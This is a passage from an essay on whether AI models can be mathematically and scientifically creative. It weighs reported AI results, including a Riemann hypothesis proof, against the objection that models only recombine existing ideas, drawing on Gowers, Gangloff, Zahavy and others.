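The evidence is strongest for models' ability to solve problems. Famous successes alone would exaggerate this ability, because companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, as Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on entire lists of problems.

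Two tests avoid much of this bias by using a fixed set of problems. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Tao reports that for seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that expert referees passed. For the other test, the research group Epoch AI collected 49 problems that nobody had solved. Yang-Hui He (2026) reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that by autumn AI alone had solved five, and people working with AI had solved another five.

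The objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis either, but for a different reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as the test of dangerously advanced AI. This means nobody chose it only after a model had solved it.

It also differs from the five striking AI results that Yang-Hui He lists from May to September 2026, which include the unit distance result. All five establish that something exists, such as a counterexample or an unusual geometric structure. That would fit Gowers's suspicion that AI was especially suited to finding examples. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros of a function, so no single example could prove it.

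Models can also connect fields. The unit distance proof is the clearest case, because the model's written reasoning shows it applying the theory of infinite towers to a problem where nobody had successfully used it before. The Riemann proof probably contains more such connections, but mathematicians can't yet say which are new or which Alpöge suggested.

Founding a theory means introducing concepts and questions that organise later work. Tao treats this as separate from solving problems and at least as important. Neither of the two main results is a clear example. Yang-Hui He applies a related test, in which an AI must raise an important conjecture by itself, state it clearly, and give mathematicians something hard enough to work on. In autumn 2026 he reported that no major AI conjecture had yet passed. In the closest cases, either people had steered the discovery or the researchers soon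 proved the conjecture themselves.

These absences are weaker evidence than they seem. Companies have mostly asked models to solve problems, and a solved problem is easier to announce than a fruitful definition. Gowers guesses that AI will soon build theories at a high level too. Mathematicians also need time to recognise a theory's value. Tao says the slowest stage is when a result becomes part of its field's standard theory. Golod and Shafarevich's towers were about sixty years old when OpenAI's model used them to answer Erdős's question.

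## If people recombine too, does the objection to AI fail?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the models only put known mathematics together in new ways. Written out as an argument, the objection is:

1. Language models only recombine what was in their training text.
2. Recombination cannot create anything new.
3. Therefore, language models cannot create anything new.

Jeffrey Heninger (2024) gives a clear version of the objection in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*. He defines this span as all the thoughts anyone has ever had, plus everything people could make by recombining them. He claims that neural networks can master recombination but never leave the span, whereas people can enlarge it. He would be surprised, for example, if by 2050 an image model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism.

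The usual reply is that people also recombine, yet they still create. Ethan Mollick, who studies business innovation, says that most new ideas "are based on combinations of existing concepts". Loukides (2023) quotes him in *Creativity Isn't Just Remixing* and answers that Beethoven needed Haydn and Mozart, but a mixture of the two would not be Beethoven.

The reply that people recombine too is meant to rebut the claim that recombination cannot create. A single human creation made entirely by recombination would refute that claim, so it doesn't matter that the evidence from psychology and patents fails to establish that all human creativity is recombination. But "recombine" must mean the same thing for people and for models. If people combine ideas and models combine only words, the reply fails. Even if it succeeds, it removes one argument against AI creativity without showing that models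 are creative.

### Words, ideas and methods

If the parts are words, the reply that people recombine too is as trivial as it would be for letters. Darwin also used mostly existing words, so a model's use of them doesn't show whether it can have a new idea.

The reply works better for methods, because mathematicians and models combine much the same ones. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), AI's results in mathematics are generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. The unit distance proof was both, and an expert who studied it called its ideas original and ingenious. So combining known methods can produce something new, whether a person or a model does it.

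Ideas are the difficult case, because a child who learns to separate weight from density seems to gain a concept rather than rearrange old ones. Recombining ideas may therefore not explain everything people create. But it is also hard to show that models only recombine ideas. Heninger points out that each layer of a neural network combines the outputs of the layer before it. Those outputs are numbers, though, not ideas. Brain cells also combine signals from other cells, and people still have new ideas. A network starts training with random parameters and no representation of "opposite", yet some trained models have one. They learned it from people's writing, so it was not new to the world, but combining numbers gave them a concept they had lacked.

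Heninger's best evidence that people can leave the span is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 1977 Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children, most of whom had only a few hundred signs or gestures they used with their families. By 1986 the pupils had created a language with verb conjugation and unusual grammatical constructions. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in that time by searching through possible gestures. This is a good argument against blind search but a weaker one against recombination, because the children may have been born with some parts of grammar.

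A chess strategy, like Kekulé's benzene ring, can count as a recombination or an addition, depending on what we treat as the parts. Strong chess programs advanced the pawn at the edge of the board more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters later learned the strategy from them. Heninger counts this as a recombination of moves rather than a new strategy, but it was new compared with the strategies people knew. He partly concedes the point when he says that if a search over smaller parts could always replace human creativity, lacking that creativity "would not be much of a restriction". But he doubts that such a search is always possible, because the right set of parts may be hard to identify or too large to search.

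### What recombination can reach

Even a single part can be enough to build a great deal. A NAND gate is a logic component with two inputs, each true or false. Its output is false only when both inputs are true. Copies of this gate can produce the basic operations of logic:

| Operation | Built from NAND alone |
|---|---|
| not a | a NAND a |
| a and b | (a NAND b) NAND (a NAND b) |
| a or b | (a NAND a) NAND (b NAND b) |

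These operations are enough to build every function whose inputs and output are true or false. You can build one by listing the cases in which the output should be true, describing each with "and" and "not", and joining the descriptions with "or". For example, "exactly one of a and b is true" becomes "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". With five inputs there are 32 possible cases, so NAND gates can build 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different functions.

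Other parts are much more limited. Combining "and" and "or" can never produce "not", however many copies a designer uses. So we can't judge how much a system can create just from knowing that it recombines. A sceptic has to identify what the system's parts, or its ways of joining them, leave out.

Finding a good combination is usually harder than making one. A thousand ideas form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 sets of three. At one minute each, without breaks, a person would need almost a year to check the pairs and about 316 years to check the sets of three. A computer is much faster, but as the sets get larger, there are soon too many for it to check as well.

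Timothy Gowers (2026) thinks people may still have an advantage in selection. He wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and in it he again put LLMs' successes down largely to broad knowledge and many attempts. Human mathematicians have to abandon bad approaches early, and good mathematicians develop a "nose" for whether they are making progress. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often got the reply that it had reduced the problem to a narrower question. This sounds promising, he writes, "until it has happened five times without any obvious progress having been made".

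Gowers suggests that published proofs teach this skill poorly because they leave out the dead ends. Developers might teach it by penalising a model for exploring too many dead ends. He would be confident that models had caught up if one found a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had thought of trying. He expects models to improve quickly and does not say they will never catch up. He published his post three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A human mathematician did some of the selecting for that proof by choosing its overall direction, so it is not a counterexample.

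### Can a search reach a new kind of object?

The most detailed attempt to say what models leave out is by Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. He argues that mathematicians create concepts in several separate ways, and that skill in one probably doesn't carry over to the others. He describes four, without claiming that the list is complete:

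- **Reflexive mathematics** turns an existing practice into an object of study. In 1936 Alan Turing considered what a human clerk does when calculating by fixed rules, and defined an abstract machine that does the same.
- **Analogical mathematics** borrows a structure from science. In the late 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a quantity from physics, to distinguish abstract systems that mathematicians had been unable to tell apart.
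- **Problem-driven mathematics** produces concepts as a by-product of solving a problem. Some problems need only an example, but others need a new theory.
- **Bridging** connects distant fields. Sometimes the link is there to be noticed, and sometimes mathematicians have to invent new machinery to make it.

Gangloff also distinguishes between conjectures proposed because somebody has noticed a pattern and those proposed because they would deliver a result somebody already wants. Gerhard Frey, for instance, built a curve from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. He proposed that the curve would break a rule that mathematicians expected all such curves to obey, so proving enough of that rule proved the theorem.

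Gangloff's main example of a problem that needed a new theory comes from Évariste Galois's work. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no formula using arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations can still be solved with arithmetic and roots, but mathematicians could not explain which ones from a list of examples. Galois associated each equation with a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions. He showed that the structure of the group determines whether the equation can be solved in this way. Mathematicians then began to study groups in their own right.

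According to Gangloff, current systems could not have made Turing's or Galois's move. Search systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for an object of a type the problem has already fixed, such as a set or a sequence. More computing power lets them search that type more thoroughly but never gives them a different type. Turing, by contrast, had nothing to search until he saw a clerk's routine as something worth formalising.

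The logic is sound, since a system that searches only among sequences will find only sequences, but it is doubtful that language models are systems of this kind. Gangloff, who calls his claim "a bet that could lose", admits that he has not proved this premise. He infers it from a study in which models did arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb, and from the results AI has produced so far. When the system itself chose what to look for, those results were nearly all examples.

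The premise is questionable because a language model produces text, and text can define any kind of mathematical object, as Turing's paper did. The unit distance problem concerns only points in a plane, but the model searched number systems of growing degree. Those number systems were already known, so the example does not refute Gangloff, but it shows that the wording of a problem need not determine everything a model considers.

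Gangloff also accepts that every new definition is, at some level, built from existing concepts. Mathematicians had studied rearrangements of an equation's solutions before Galois. If Galois made a new type of object from such parts, then recombination can sometimes reach a new type, much as NAND gates can produce "or". A model's reaching a new type would then not be impossible, but it would still be unclear how the model could recognise which of the many combinations deserves a name and a theory.

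Gangloff suggests that a new concept can be recognised in hindsight because it is typically short and lets mathematicians prove results they couldn't before, whereas a counterexample is typically long and specific to one problem. He would lose his bet if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the Riemann proof, so it hasn't settled the matter.

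### Einstein's elevator

Gangloff was responding to a broader argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes a cause or new rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy argues that models have mastered induction and are close to mastering deduction, but cannot use abduction to arrive at new axioms. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

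Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. Objects the physicist releases seem to fall as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this principle by simulating a bodily experience, which language models cannot do. Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated physical world in which it can act and see what happens.

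*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) answers with the example of Max Planck. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. He was seeking a formula for the radiation of hot objects and did not draw on imagined bodily experience, which makes his proposal a strong counterexample to the claim that abduction needs a body. He did borrow Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements, so even this new idea relied partly on existing work.

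Balani and Panda still think models lack something. They argue that a system gives up a rule only if its errors have physical consequences for it, and that a model with fixed parameters faces none. But a strong reason to drop a rule need not be physical. Planck dropped one because the classical approaches he trusted had failed. Balani and Panda's argument also leaves out training, when errors do change a model's parameters.

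*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a model that was given a figure from work on the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the mathematics in the figure was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer claims only that one such case can refute a universal claim that AI "cannot" do something. The model recognised that two known structures are the same, which is easier than proposing a new law of nature.

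Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, 2026) tested one step of the jump, which is giving up a natural assumption when it no longer fits. In the simplest problem, a model has to describe a hidden set of items and an operation on them. Doing the operation twice puts everything back, and one particular item never moves. With no other rules, the natural answer is a set containing only that item. The researchers then added that the operation must move something and that the set can have at most three items. Two items are not enough, because swapping them would move the one that has to stay. The answer is three items, where one stays and the other two swap places.

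GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Two older models that answer without written reasoning almost always broke a rule. The best models can therefore drop their first assumption. But Shi and colleagues supplied the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which conditions a new theory should satisfy.

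*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Zahavy's limit is still disputed because laboratory tests have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist, an AI research system. These results are evidence of useful abduction, or forming hypotheses to explain observations, but a successful hypothesis can rest entirely on existing axioms.

### Does training to predict rule out new ideas?

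A model trained to reduce its prediction error can learn to do more than repeat what people have already written, although some sceptics argue otherwise. For example, there are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which form about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs, so a training text can include only a tiny fraction of their sums. A model that has learned addition can still give a correct sum it never saw, because the procedure that reduces its error on familiar sums also works for the others. This doesn't show that training for prediction produces new concepts, because the idea of addition was not new to the model.

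Zahavy makes a narrower argument, and addition is not a counterexample to it. When Einstein began work on general relativity, Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet. A system that only minimized its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and so no reason to rethink space and time.

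But a conflict with another theory, like bad predictions, can be a sign that a theory needs replacing. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was troubled by the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy thinks a modern AI could plausibly spot such a conflict, though not invent the principle that resolves it. Developers also reward models for correct solutions, which need not resemble any existing text. This works best when a solution can be checked at once, but astronomers measured the bending of starlight, a crucial test of Einstein's theory, only years after he published it.

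Another reply is that models learn from the writing of people who had new ideas, including papers that introduced groups, Turing machines and quanta and explained why they were needed. A network that represents how a difficulty can lead to a new definition should predict such papers better. It might therefore learn a general way of forming concepts, as it can learn a general way of adding.

This is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for addition. Training text contains far fewer new theories than sums, and as Gowers points out, published work hides much of the thinking behind it. Balani and Panda also describe an objection much like approximate retrieval, that a model may only be reworking explanations from its training text. One could test this by training a model only on text written before 1907, when Einstein had the idea behind the elevator, and seeing whether it could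 reach his principle. Success would be strong evidence, but failure would be harder to interpret because today's models learn from far more text than survives from before 1907.

### Intention, experience and the value of human work

Some people would not call a model creative even if it founded a new theory, because they think a creator must have intentions or feelings. This objection doesn't depend on whether the model recombines old ideas. A model without either would not count as creative however new its concepts were, even though a person who deliberately rearranged old ideas could.

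In The MIT Press Reader, Keith Holyoak accepts that AI programs can produce novel and useful things. But he thinks their lack of emotions, consciousness and individuality may be a limit they cannot overcome in art, where the creator tries to convey an experience. Even if he is right about art, the argument does not apply to mathematics, because a counterexample refutes a conjecture whether or not its discoverer felt anything.

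Intention matters more to discovery, because somebody has to decide what to look for. Zahavy points out that Einstein was trying to build a theory of the physical world, not to prove a stated theorem. A person who gives a model its goal deserves part of the credit for the result. However, researchers don't need to decide whether a system is conscious before observing whether it chooses a problem and keeps working towards a solution.

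How much people value a work is a separate question. Loukides argues that what matters in a poem such as Wordsworth's "Tintern Abbey" is that a human being had those thoughts, though he acknowledges that this attitude is fairly modern and that Chaucer would have found it strange. Human authorship also does not make a work original, since a person who imitates Vermeer's style produces something derivative too.

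Suppose a reader loves an anonymous poem and then learns that a model wrote it. The poem's comparisons are as new as before, but the reader can no longer take it as a record of what somebody felt. That may be a good reason to value the poem less, but it is not evidence that the model copied it.
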